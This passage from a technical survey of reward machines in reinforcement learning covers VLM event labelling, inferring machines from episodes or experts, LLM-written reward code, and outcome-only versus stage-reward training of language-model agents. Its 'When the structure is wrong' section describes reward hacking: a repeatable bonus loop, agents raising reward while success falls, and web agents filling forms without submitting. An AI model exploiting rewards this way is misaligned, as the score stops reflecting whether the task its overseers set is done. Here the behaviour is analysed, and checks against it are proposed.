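Ground-Compose-Reinforce, a 2025 method by some of the researchers behind Li and colleagues' paper, learns to recognise events from a fixed set of labelled episodes. According to *RM-VLM*, people choose the events and label the episodes, a classifier learns from the labels, and the agent treats the classifier's output as correct. The method also learns to estimate how close the agent is to causing each event. For "red and triangle", it takes the lower of the estimates for "red" and "triangle". This can be too optimistic, because an agent between a red circle and a blue triangle may appear close to a red triangle that is on the other side of the grid.

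RM-VLM replaces the human labels with those of a vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B. For each event, the model answers a question about an image, such as whether the agent is on a red object. Querying the model at every step of online training is too slow, so a small classifier learns from the model's answers.

Ground-Compose-Reinforce and RM-VLM had the same success rates in GeoGrid. Both used PPO and trained their classifiers on the same 1,000 episodes, Ground-Compose-Reinforce with the true labels and RM-VLM with Gemma's. But GeoGrid's images are simple, and Gemma labelled them with 99.6% accuracy.

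Gemma was less accurate on OGBench-Scene, where a simulated robot arm handles a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. Its accuracy was 75% at detecting whether the drawer was open and 59% at detecting whether the window was open. The window was open in 36% of frames, so always answering "not open" would have been 64% accurate.

RM-VLM handles such errors by adding two kinds of knowledge to the belief. First, the machine includes necessary earlier steps, such as unlocking the drawer before opening it, so a false "drawer open" can't complete the task while the machine still records the drawer as locked. Second, RM-VLM uses facts about which events occur together. In GeoGrid, every object has both a colour and a shape, so if the detector reports red but no shape, the report is probably false. In the paper's example, 94% of the belief then stays on "not there yet". If the detector reports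 red and a circle, 84% of the belief moves to "reached red".

The table shows success rates in percent on OGBench-Scene for an offline algorithm, which learns from recorded episodes. In the second column, there was no reward machine, and Gemma judged whether the whole task was complete.

| Task | Gemma judges whole task | Labels at face value | Belief by the basic formula | RM-VLM's belief | True labels |
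|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 73 | 59 | 49 | 98 | 98 |
| Close and lock both | 9 | 16 | 13 | 53 | 97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 2 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 86 |
| Put cube in drawer and open window | 0 | 53 | 44 | 73 | 72 |

The basic belief did no better than treating the labels as correct, and often did worse, so the added knowledge appears to be essential. Some of that knowledge is in the machine, since the two simpler methods used machines without states such as "unlocked". Imitating the recorded actions without any reward succeeded 60% of the time, so opening the drawer and window was also fairly easy.

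The results also depended on the learning algorithm. With the same labels, flow Q-learning, another offline algorithm, raised success on the closing and locking task from 53% to 92% but did worse on both cube tasks.

### What the designer still has to do

Each method removes some of the designer's work and leaves or adds other work:

| Method | What reports the events | What people still supply |
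|---|---|---|
| History network | A network that predicts the machine state | True events for the training episodes, and true rewards while the policy learns |
| Prob-IRM | An existing detector | The detector, its error rates and the true outcome of each episode |
| Symbolic machines | Conditions on the state | Meaningful state variables, conditions or templates for them, and true rewards |
| Ground-Compose-Reinforce | A trained classifier | A list of events and labelled episodes |
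| RM-VLM | A vision-language model | A description of the scene, example images and enough true labels to estimate the model's error rates |

Labelling by hand can take a long time. The GeoGrid episodes contain 46,890 steps, and with five events per step that makes about 234,000 labels. At one second per label, a person would need about 65 hours. The experiments avoid this work because a simulator provides the labels automatically. Labelling takes less time per task if the designer can use the same events for many tasks.

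RM-VLM comes closest to removing this work, but its experiments rely on help that a real robot wouldn't have. The researchers re-rendered the robot scenes with a transparent arm so it wouldn't hide the drawer or window. They also trained the policies with events, reward machines and co-occurrence rules written by experts, although a language model reproduced these accurately in separate tests. In GeoGrid, the recorded episodes came from a policy that usually moved towards the correct next object, so someone had to know the stages of the task before collecting the data.

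So far, these methods mostly replace programming with labelling and checking. This is still useful when nobody can write the program, such as one that recognises coffee in an image.

### What tests on real robots should measure

All the experiments above ran in simulation. A useful real-world test would have a robot fetch coffee in an ordinary office, with a person judging whether each delivery succeeded. It could compare a vision-language model combined with a belief against a purpose-built detector, such as a scale in the robot's tray, and against a recurrent policy that learns only from success or failure.

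Researchers should record the hours of human work for the first task and for the tenth. The method has removed most of the work if the tenth task needs only a sentence describing it. If that task still needs new labels and new measurements of the detector's errors, the method has only shifted the work to labelling and measurement.

Researchers should also measure how errors cluster. If errors were independent, about 3,000 event-free frames without a false report would give 95% confidence that the false-report rate is below 0.1%. A camera can record that many in a few minutes, but if they all show the same cup in the same light, they provide much less evidence. Assuming the wrong error rate can make an agent fail. In GeoGrid, with 5% of labels flipped, RM-VLM succeeded 52% of the time when it assumed the correct rate, 54% when it assumed half that rate and 0% when it assumed double. The test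 should therefore use different cups, lighting and rooms from those used to measure the detector's errors.

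## Who writes the structure: designers, data or language models

Most of the methods described so far start from a machine or program that a person has already written. The office machine takes only a few minutes to write, but Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, call the job "challenging and prone to errors" for any non-trivial task. The structure can also come from other sources, which need different inputs:

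| What writes the structure | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A designer | Knowledge of the task's stages |
| A search through the agent's own episodes | Event detectors, and rewards or observations to explain |
| A search through an expert's behaviour | The expert's policy and a model of the environment |
| A planner | Abstract actions, with the conditions and effects of each |
| A language model | A description in words, and simulator variables that its code can read |

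### The smallest machine that fits the rewards

Suppose the coffee robot has no machine, but it can detect coffee and the office, and it receives the true reward. It records three episodes, shown here without the steps on which nothing happened:

| Episode | Events | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | coffee, office | 0, 1 |
| 2 | office, office | 0, 0 |
| 3 | coffee, coffee, office | 0, 0, 1 |

A search for the smallest machine that gives these rewards could reason as follows:

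1. A machine with one state gives the same reward for every visit to the office. Episode 1 has a visit that earned 1 and episode 2 has visits that earned 0, so the machine needs at least two states.
2. In the starting state $u_0$, the office earns 0, as episode 2 shows. In episode 1 it earned 1 after the coffee, so coffee must move the machine to another state, $u_1$, where the office earns 1.
3. The second visit in episode 2 also earned 0, so the first visit must have left the machine in $u_0$.
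4. In episode 3, the office earned 1 after two coffees, so a second coffee must leave the machine in $u_1$.

The result is the office machine without its rule about decorations. No episode contains a broken decoration, so a machine that ignores decorations fits the data perfectly.

In 2020, Zhe Xu and colleagues proposed joint inference, which runs this kind of search while the agent learns. The agent trains with its current guess at the reward machine. When an episode's rewards contradict the guess, a solver finds the smallest machine that fits the recorded episodes, and the agent continues training with that machine. Some learned Q-values can carry over, though Varricchione and colleagues note that this isn't always possible.

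They also point out that such methods assume the agent sometimes completes the task. Until the coffee robot makes its first delivery, a one-state machine that always gives a reward of 0 fits every episode. An inferred machine can describe the task only after that delivery, so it can't help the robot achieve it as a designer's machine does.

### A machine that predicts what comes next

The smallest machine is a poor choice when the agent sees only part of the environment. In the world with the button and the cookie, a one-state machine that gives 1 for eating a cookie explains every reward, but it doesn't record where the cookie might be. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore search for a machine that predicts which events can come next.

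For each machine state $u$ and set of current events $\sigma$, let $N_{u,\sigma}$ be the set of observations that have followed in the recorded episodes, where an observation is the set of events true at one moment. The search minimises

$$\sum_{\text{steps}} \log |N_{u,\sigma}|$$

When the agent is in the hallway, five things can come next if the machine has no memory: the orange room, or the green or blue room with or without a cookie. The penalty is $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. If the machine state records that the cookie is in the green room, only three remain possible, and the penalty falls to $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The search therefore favours machines that record where the cookie is.

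The agent first collects data from 200,000 random steps. It then searches for a reward machine, starting from a random one with at most ten states and changing one transition at a time as long as this lowers the objective value, before restarting from another random machine. If the agent later observes something inconsistent with the machine, it searches again. When it finds a better machine, it learns a new policy from scratch.

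In three worlds where the agent could see only its current room, this method reached the best possible policy in one and came close in another. In the third, harder world, the agent had to track two keys, and sharing experience between machine states helped considerably. Agents with recurrent networks, including PPO, made little progress in any of the worlds, even though the comparison favoured them by plotting their best performance over all runs against the new method's median.

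The search can miss facts that change only how likely something is. In one of the paper's examples, a hidden force pushes the agent away from a cookie, and a button turns the force off. The agent can still reach the cookie with the force on, but much less often. Pressing the button doesn't change which events are possible, so the search may not record it.

### Inferring stages from an expert

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents a method that infers reward machines without event detectors or rewards. The method instead requires an expert whose policy is already optimal, which it can query for the probability of each action after any sequence of states.

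In the corridor between the coffee and the office, for example, an expert goes one way after some histories and the other way after others. Since the robot is in the same cell each time, histories followed by different moves must lead to different machine states. A solver looks for transitions and labels that separate every such pair. Shehab and colleagues proved that histories longer than $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps add no constraints, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of machine states allowed. With 16 cells and four machine states, this limit is 256 steps.

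Long before that, the number of histories becomes unmanageable. For a robot that patrols four rooms in a 4-by-4 grid, histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs to separate, which took up about 25 gigabytes. The active version queries the expert only about pairs on which the remaining candidate machines are evenly divided. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, the answer eliminates about half the candidates. This version stored 292,000 pairs and took 59 minutes instead of 120. With the larger of two samples of candidates, 29 of 30 runs recovered the true stages and labels, apart from their names.

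In a warehouse task, the method gave the danger zone its own label without access to any labels or rewards. An agent that already has an optimal policy doesn't need help with the same task, so the method is more useful for finding out what an existing controller is doing. A separate step has to compute the rewards. The experiments used only small grids and exact action probabilities, which a robot's owner would have to estimate from recordings.

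### Machines from a planner

A planner needs no episodes because the designer lists abstract actions, such as "get wood", with each action's conditions and effects. In a Minecraft-like game, for example, the agent can make an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed.

Earlier work turned a single plan into a reward machine. If that plan is "wood, iron, factory", the agent gets no credit for collecting the iron first or for making a rope bridge instead. Varricchione and colleagues instead generate every partial-order plan. Such a plan fixes the order of two actions only when one must come before the other. They combine these plans into a "maximally permissive" machine, which gives a reward of −1 on each step until the agent reaches the goal.

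The best policy for this machine is provably at least as good as the best policy for a machine based on any one of the plans. If the designer's list covers every stage that the fastest route passes through, the best policy for the machine is also the fastest way to reach the goal.

The experiments used three tasks, each with ten maps of 41 by 41 cells, and trained every agent for 10 million steps. Agents with the permissive machine ended with higher rewards than agents with single-plan machines but took longer to learn. The size of the machine probably explains part of the delay. The paper's construction gives the permissive machine for the bridge nine states, while a machine for one fixed sequence of three actions needs only four.

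On one map, the agent had to obtain either gold or a gem. It took 60 steps with either the permissive machine or a machine for the gem plan, and 63 with a machine for reaching the gold by rope bridge. With the iron-bridge machine, it never completed the task. So a designer who knows the best plan gains nothing from the other plans, but in these tasks the best plan depended on where the agent started.

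The planner can also use only what the designer has listed. If the list leaves out grass, no plan includes a rope bridge. In the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of abstract actions.

### ARM-FM: a language model writes the machine

In ARM-FM, a language model receives a description of the task in words and a picture of the environment, and writes everything the agent needs:

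1. A generator writes the machine's states, transitions and rewards. Its prompt asks for as few states as possible and for rewards that mark progress.
2. A critic, which is a language model with a different prompt, looks for missing cases, unreachable states and rewards that the agent could exploit. The generator then revises the machine. A person can replace the critic in any round.
3. The models write and check a short Python function for each event.
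4. The generator writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key", and a language model turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

For a task in the grid world MiniGrid, the reward machine gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up a key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal, and takes back 0.2 if the agent loses the key. The function for the key event checks whether the agent is carrying a key. It reads this from the simulator's variables, so it wouldn't work on a robot that has only a camera.

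The policy receives the embedding of the current instruction along with the agent's observation. The instructions "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar embeddings, even when they appear in different reward machines, so what the agent learns about one can help it with the other.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested ARM-FM in four kinds of environment:

- On three long MiniGrid tasks with locked doors, the agent earned nearly the maximum reward. Plain DQN, DQN with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose the actions itself all made no progress.
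- In Craftium, a three-dimensional world like Minecraft, the agent learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. PPO without the machine made almost no progress.
- In Meta-World, where a simulated arm handles objects, agents with the machine succeeded more often on most tasks than agents rewarded only for success. Adding an exploration bonus improved most of the results further.
- In XLand-MiniGrid, one agent learned up to ten tasks at once. It also solved a new task that combined subtasks from two tasks it had trained on.

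An ablation on XLand-MiniGrid, which removed one part at a time, showed that the agent needed both the machine's rewards and the embeddings. With only the embeddings, it had little to learn from, and its success fell quickly as the number of tasks grew. It could learn several tasks from the rewards alone, but it had no information about which subgoal was active. The full version still did well with ten tasks.

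These results show that a generated machine is much better than no machine, but the experiments include no handwritten machine, so we can't tell whether a generated one is as good as a designer's. The agents with machines also received information from the simulator's variables that the other agents lacked, and each result is an average over only three random seeds.

People also had to correct some of the machines. In one MiniGrid task, the first version did not cover the case where the agent drops the key. In another, the first version gave too few rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. In Meta-World, agents learned to grasp the object without moving it to its destination until a person rescaled the rewards. The Craftium machine needed no correction, probably because the language model had already learned how such games work.

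To measure quality on a larger scale, the researchers had several open models write reward machines for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Larger models produced correct machines and code more often. However, another language model judged correctness, and it came from the same Qwen family as one of the best generators, so the two may miss the same errors.

### Reward code, with and without stages

A language model can also write the whole reward as ordinary code. Eureka, a system from 2023, has the model write several reward functions, trains a policy with each, and uses the results to write better ones. This evolutionary search is slow because every candidate requires a full training run.

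Unlike Eureka, LEARN-Opt (2025) works without the environment's source code or a ready-made measure of success. The language model derives its own measure from a description of the system and the goal. LEARN-Opt performed as well as Eureka or better, but the average candidate reward failed, so the designer has to run the process several times and keep the best result. An error in the model's interpretation of the goal can affect both the reward and the measure used to choose it.

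Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, argue that writing one reward for a whole complex task is too difficult, and they divide the task into stages. In a single call, GPT-4o writes a list of subtasks, such as "move to object" and "grasp object", a function that works out the current subtask, and a function $\Phi(s)$ that measures overall progress. The agent's reward is

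$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \text{a bonus for success}$$

The first two terms are potential-based shaping, with progress as the potential. On two robot-arm tasks, the method succeeded almost every time, while the other methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. These included Text2Reward, in which a language model writes one reward function for the whole task. On Meta-World, replacing the generated reward with the benchmark's own expert-written one significantly reduced success.

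The function for the current subtask reads only the current state, so this program has no memory. That is enough for a robot arm if the state shows whether the gripper is holding the object.

*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses reward programs with stages that keep track of progress, for a humanoid robot that pushes, carries and kicks boxes. Each stage has its own reward code and a condition for moving to the next. The robot's controller stays fixed and can pursue a new reward without further training, so testing a program takes a batch of simulated attempts instead of a training run. A language model revises the stages and reward terms, while a numerical optimiser tunes the constants. The table shows average success over eight families of tasks.

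| Reward program | Constants tuned | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | No | 8.0% |
| Written by a person | Yes | 18.0% |
| Language model's first attempt | No | 32.2% |
| Language model's first attempt | Yes | 34.6% |
| Revised by the language model after tests | Yes | 86.5% |

Tuning alone helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from revising the structure. Allowing only one stage reduced success from 86.5% to 44.7%. Nobody revised the person's program after tests, so the comparison doesn't show how well a person would do with the same feedback.

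Successful programs go into a library for later tasks. With the full library, the robot moved an object from one support to another in 8 of 10 attempts, and in none without it. The robot still stacked two boxes in only 4 of 10 attempts.

Language models can also write an agent's behaviour instead of its rewards. InnateCoder (2025) has a model write programs for playing a game, extracts parts of them as options, and searches for a complete policy that combines them. In the strategy game MicroRTS and the simple robot world Karel, it needed fewer trials than versions that used no options or learned them from experience. A bad reward does more harm than a bad option because it changes which policy counts as best, while a bad option wastes some of the search but can be left out of the policy.

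### When the structure is wrong

A common mistake is a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly. The Meta-World reward machine printed in the ARM-FM paper gives 0.2 when the gripper comes near the object and 0.4 for grasping it. Dropping the object subtracts 0.4 and returns the machine to its starting state. The agent can then earn the 0.2 again, so each round of approaching, grasping and dropping the object gives a net reward of 0.2.

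If a round takes five steps and the discount factor is 0.99, repeating it forever yields a total discounted reward of about 4. Going straight to the goal earns at most 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.9 from the machine, plus the environment's reward for success. The published agents still learned most of the tasks. But the paper states that none of its machines contains such a loop, and this one does, even though the critic's instructions mention exploitable rewards and a person had adjusted the machine's values.

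Zhang and colleagues observed a similar problem in training. When they gave the agent a reward equal to its progress at every step, its total reward kept rising while its success rate fell. An agent that stays at a progress of 0.9 can collect up to 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90 this way. With potential-based shaping, it loses 0.009 per step by staying there, and its total loss can never exceed the 0.9 it gained by reaching that point.

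Missing or careless conditions are harder to notice. In one ARM-FM machine, the event "entered goal room" is true whenever the agent is in the five leftmost columns, which is correct only for certain layouts. Entering the room earns 0.3 and ends the machine, so an agent that enters before picking up the ball can no longer earn the machine's reward of 1 for the ball. Training still worked, perhaps because the agent also received the environment's own reward.

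### What a designer can check

Some of these errors are easy to find before training. A standard graph algorithm can list every loop with a positive total reward, and would find the one in the Meta-World machine. A program can also check that every reward belongs to a transition that exists. The printed Craftium machine fails this check, since it lists all four rewards under the first state, where only the reward for wood matches a transition. This is probably a misprint, because the agent did learn the later stages.

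A designer can also test the machine on short sequences of events. For the coffee task, "coffee, decoration, office" should earn 0, and "office, coffee, office" should earn 1. The designer can also have two language models write the machine independently and run the results side by side. Two machines with five states each have at most 25 pairs of states to search, and if their rewards ever differ, the search finds a sequence of events that shows it. The designer then only has to decide which machine is right about that sequence. This comparison doesn't catch mistakes that both models make.

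During training, the designer should measure success separately from reward, which is how Zhang and colleagues noticed their problem. InterEvolve enforces this separation with a verifier that checks every program against fixed criteria, such as staying upright and keeping hands off the box. The language model that writes the rewards can't change the verifier. But a language model helps write the criteria at the start, so they need checking too.

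None of these checks can establish that the designer has specified the right task. Varricchione and colleagues write that the best policy an agent can learn for a reward machine may not be the best one for the task. If Andre and Russell set the penalty for late mail too high, a reward machine with the same penalty would also teach the robot to wait in the mail room. A designer who forgets about the decorations will probably leave them out of the machine, the test sequences and the definition of success.

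## Can agents find the structure by themselves?

Every method described so far assumes that a task's stages are worth writing down or inferring explicitly. The opposing view is that an agent with enough memory, data and computation will learn what it needs to know about the stages, and that a separate description will eventually hinder it.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped introduce options, gives the best-known argument for this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He finds the same pattern across 70 years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in their own knowledge of the problem, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a general method that relies on search or learning does better once computation becomes cheap enough. Sutton wants "agents that can discover like we can" rather than ones containing what people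 have already discovered.

His own hallway options are a small example, since an agent limited to them fell behind once the goal was no longer in a hallway.

Sutton's argument applies more strongly to some interfaces than to others. People still gave the winning chess and Go programs the rules and the definition of a win. A partial program is more like advice on how to play, which is the kind of knowledge Sutton expects computation to replace. A reward machine that only defines the task is closer to the rules, but a designer who adds bonuses for intermediate stages, or has the agent learn a separate option for each one, is also giving advice.

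Memory strengthens the case that agents can find the structure by themselves. A recurrent network can in principle remember that the robot has coffee without anyone defining a "has coffee" state. Language-model agents keep a transcript of everything they have done. Their reward is typically zero until the end of the response, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues. If such training works on long tasks, designers may not need to define the stages.

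The usual reply is that a network has to learn what to remember. The agent may never learn this if reward is rare or only loosely connected to what it should have remembered.

### When reward alone produces memory

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested this by hiding an automaton from the agent. Each step adds a symbol to a sequence, and each symbol moves the automaton to its next state. The agent chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and the environment picks one at random on the others. The agent sees every symbol but never the automaton's state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the sequence ends in an accepting state.

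In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the number of 1s must be even at the end. Random choices succeed half the time. An agent that remembers whether the count is odd or even can always succeed if it controls the last step, and succeeds half the time otherwise, so the best possible success rate is 75%.

Allchin measured the agent's reward as a share of the best possible, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the automaton's state from the agent's network. That network, a common type of recurrent network called a GRU, predicted the state perfectly when trained directly to do so, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. It therefore had enough capacity, and any failure under reinforcement learning was a failure to learn.

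The outcome depended on the learning algorithm and the task. On parity, A2C earned 66% of the best possible reward, about the same as random play, and five times as much training made no difference. PPO reached about 80%. When the agent had to make a binary number divisible by 3, extra training raised A2C from 51% to 95%. PPO reached 94% on that task but only 46% when the divisor was 11. An agent that also trained to predict the true state earned 89% with a divisor of 11.

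Allchin's possible explanation for why parity is hard is that later random symbols hide the effect of earlier choices. If an agent adds a 1 early on and the environment later adds a random symbol, the final count is equally likely to be odd or even. Unless the agent already reacts to later symbols, its early choice affects the reward only if the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, the chance of that is about one in a thousand. This does not prove that learning must fail.

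The same difficulty can arise in any permutation automaton, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state. The office machine is not a permutation automaton. Reaching the coffee leads to "has coffee" whether or not the robot already had some, so the robot can then forget everything that happened before.

Allchin tested 153 new random automata with three to seven states, with five PPO runs for each. The probe failed to recover the state adequately for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others. These shares don't apply to automata in general, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata, which are the hard kind. Agents earned at least 85% of the best possible reward in only two of the 106 failures, so they rarely did well without the state.

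These results support both sides. PPO learned all of Allchin's hand-written workflow tasks, including some that required completing a series of stages, and all seven automata extracted from real business and medical records. Most designers' reward machines look more like these than like parity. But the extracted automata were very simple, and five had only two states. Random play also earns a reward half the time on parity, so that task doesn't test whether an agent can reach its first reward.

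Knowledge supplied by the designer did help with the hard tasks. When Allchin added potential-based shaping computed from the true automaton, the probe's accuracy on parity rose to 30 percentage points above always guessing the most common state, compared with 13 to 20 points for PPO alone and 28 points with training to predict the state. An extra signal that revealed the state on 10% of steps also helped. In the task with divisor 5, PPO earned 90% of the best possible reward with this signal, compared with 50% in one set of runs and 72% in another without it.

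### The language-model test

Allchin also presented the automata to Qwen2.5 language models as series of tool calls with arbitrary symbol names. On sequences of eight steps, the probe could read part of the state before any training. On longer sequences, even models fine-tuned to predict the state did badly. For divisors of 3, 5 and 7, they achieved 48% to 62% of the possible improvement over chance at eight steps, but only 13% to 25% at 24 steps. Models with 14 billion parameters did no better at 24 steps than models with 1.5 billion.

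In the main reinforcement learning test, the divisor was 7 and the agent chose 80% of the symbols. Five of six PPO runs came close to the best possible reward, but four of them then fell below the level of random play, and the fifth fell to about half the best reward.

The models had to answer without writing any reasoning, so that they couldn't store the state in their own text. This was necessary for the probe, but it removed the memory a language-model agent normally uses. An agent that can write "odd so far" after each symbol has a much easier task. Allchin describes the test, which used small models from 2024, as a feasibility check.

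### Memory needs the right experience

Allchin's tests mostly concern memory. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) also varied exploration in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. They used PPO to train agents with five kinds of recurrent memory and one without memory, with ten runs for each combination. Some agents received a bonus for reaching places they had not yet visited in the current episode.

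In the MysteryPath environment, the agent has to follow an invisible path to a goal. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent should remember which steps failed. The table shows success rates in percent. The agents in the last three columns had a changed reward and no exploration bonus.

| Memory | Reward at goal only | Same, with exploration bonus | Reward for progress along path | Reward for revisiting known cells | Penalty for leaving path |
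|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14 | 18 | 31 | 3 | 0 |
| LSTM | 14 | 17 | 26 | 6 | 0 |
| RetNet | 16 | 56 | 75 | 7 | 0 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 | 63 | 67 | 2 | 0 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 | 34 | 44 | 2 | 0 |
| None | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

More frequent rewards for progress raised success for every agent with memory, but equally frequent rewards for revisiting known cells nearly stopped those agents from learning. The penalty was only 1/128 per wrong step and didn't change the best policy, but the agents learned to stay on safe cells until time ran out. The exploration bonus stopped this behavior in agents with a suitable memory.

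In one of the other two environments, the agent had to find an object near the start and remember it until it reached a junction. Without the bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet agents chose correctly about half the time, which is no better than chance. With it, they chose correctly 91% to 98% of the time. In the other environment, the agent was shown ten symbols and had to repeat them in reverse. The bonus had almost no effect there, since the agent saw the symbols whatever it did. GRU and LSTM agents succeeded about 90% of the time. RetNet agents never did, although they had been among the best on the invisible path, so a designer who relies on learned memory still has to choose a kind that suits the task.

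Malegaonkar and colleagues use reward machines to explain the differences. For the invisible path, a machine with a single state is enough to define the reward, which is 1 for reaching the goal. The agent needs to remember the path, but the reward can be computed without that memory, so giving the agent this machine's state would add nothing. The same was true of the smallest machine for the world with the button and the cookie.

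Neither study gave any agent the machine state as an input, so neither directly compared learned memory with a reward machine. Both used only on-policy algorithms and small, artificial tasks.

### Direct comparisons with recurrent agents

In every direct comparison in earlier sections, agents with a machine did better than recurrent PPO. Recurrent PPO came closest in the smaller of Varricchione and colleagues' two arenas, where it improved considerably but never matched PPO with a stack machine, which learned the task almost immediately.

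These comparisons probably understate what learned memory can do. Researchers proposing a machine-based method ran them, and Varricchione and colleagues used a standard recurrent PPO implementation with an LSTM memory. On the invisible path, the LSTM gained 3 points from the exploration bonus, while GatedDeltaNet gained 46. A stronger test would give the recurrent agent one of the newer memories and an exploration bonus.

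### Outcome-only training of language-model agents

The best evidence for doing without stages comes from language models. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday apps. The agent earned a reward only if its final result passed every test. Its success rate rose from 32% to 83% with just 90 training tasks. A similar method raised a smaller model's success rate on real software repairs from 31% to 48%.

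They argue that earlier work blamed sparse rewards for a problem caused by too few attempts. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ contains both outcomes is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For a hard task with $p = 0.05$, this is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. Reducing the group from 32 to 8 lowered the AppWorld score by 16.4 points, though it also meant a quarter as many attempts in total. Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the share of tests passed lowered the score by 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance, since each version was trained only once.

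*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on a travel-planning benchmark. All models first learned from 1,198 successful examples. The table shows success rates (%) by model size (billions of parameters).

| Reward | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
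| Credit for each rule satisfied, plus success | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Credit for each complete set of rules, plus success | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Credit for each rule at first, success only later | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

Outcome-only feedback was within 3.3 points of the best reward at every model size, and the best reward changed from one size to another. Wu and colleagues still conclude that outcome-only feedback is insufficient, because it was never the best. When the largest model trained with credit for each rule, its average score on unrelated question-answering tests fell from 41.9% to 36.7%, compared with a fall to 38.7% with outcome-only feedback.

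In both papers, partial credit arrived at the end of the attempt and depended on the final result. Neither tested rewards for completing stages along the way.

### Evidence for rewarding intermediate steps

Other results favour more detailed rewards. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), outcome-only GRPO improved at software repair for 15 training steps, then fell back to about its starting level by step 20. With rewards at several levels of detail, performance improved steadily for all 30 steps. But Pu and colleagues found that small changes to how GRPO reuses its data could lower scores by 17 points, so the outcome-only version may just have been poorly tuned. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) used milestones to raise a 12-billion-parameter model to 43% on a web-browsing benchmark, ahead of earlier open models. It also changed other parts of the training,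 and its reward shaping is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that outcome-only training made agents better at finishing tasks but not at choosing individual steps. On FrozenLake, a small grid world, the trained model chose a better action than the original model in only 43% of situations, but in 66% of those immediately after a mistake. Much of the improvement therefore came from recovering after errors, and it shrank when the agent had few turns. Recovering doesn't help when the first mistake ends the attempt, as breaking a decoration does for the coffee robot.

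Rewards based on the exact value of each step largely fixed this on FrozenLake. On a function-calling benchmark, where nobody could compute exact values, two methods that assign credit in more detail did no better than GRPO. A reward machine falls between these cases, since it can detect that a stage is complete but doesn't give the value of every step.

Stage rewards can also backfire. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes web agents that earned rewards for individual steps and learned to keep filling in fields without ever submitting the form. Rewarding steps only when the whole task succeeds prevents this, but an agent that never succeeds then receives no reward.

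### Which tasks still need supplied structure

Whether an agent can learn from final outcomes alone depends largely on how often it already completes each stage. Suppose a task has 20 stages and a pretrained language model completes each with probability 0.9. It finishes the whole task about 12% of the time, so a group of 32 attempts has a 98% chance of containing both successes and failures, which gives outcome-only training plenty to learn from. If the probability per stage is 0.5, the agent finishes about once in a million attempts, and using larger groups is no longer practical. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports the same exponential growth in the number of samples needed, including a simulated task that took more than 12 million samples to produce one success.

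A robot that starts from nothing is worse off, because with the one in ten chance per stage assumed earlier for the coffee robot, ten times as much computation gets it only one stage further. But if the robot receives a reward for each stage, it can learn the stages one after another, and the number of attempts it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages.

Supplied structure should therefore help most when an agent has little prior skill, the task has many stages, and each attempt takes a lot of resources. It should also help when the agent has to keep an exact count or can't undo a mistake. It helps much less when a language-model agent already succeeds sometimes and has a full transcript. For a task like the invisible path, the designer would need to supply more than the smallest machine that defines the reward.

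### A comparison at equal computation

Most of the experiments above give agents the same number of steps or updates. Sutton's argument is about what happens as computation grows, so a fair test needs several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 times a starting amount. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) did part of this for language models. It kept the training budget fixed at about 220,000 while varying the share of reward that came from intermediate reasoning steps. When none of the reward came from these steps, performance on one of four kinds of reasoning task fell below its level before training. A 20% share was enough to prevent this. The paper didn't repeat the comparison at much larger budgets.

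For the coffee robot, researchers could compare three agents. The first would have a modern recurrent memory and an exploration bonus, the second would also receive the machine state as input, and the third would add counterfactual experience or stage rewards. The compute budget should include training the event detectors and using any language model that writes the machine. Researchers should record the designer's hours separately. The tasks should range from two stages to eight, and some should require exact counting. For language models, the equivalent test would fix the total amount of generated text and compare many attempts rewarded only for the outcome with fewer attempts that earn stage rewards.

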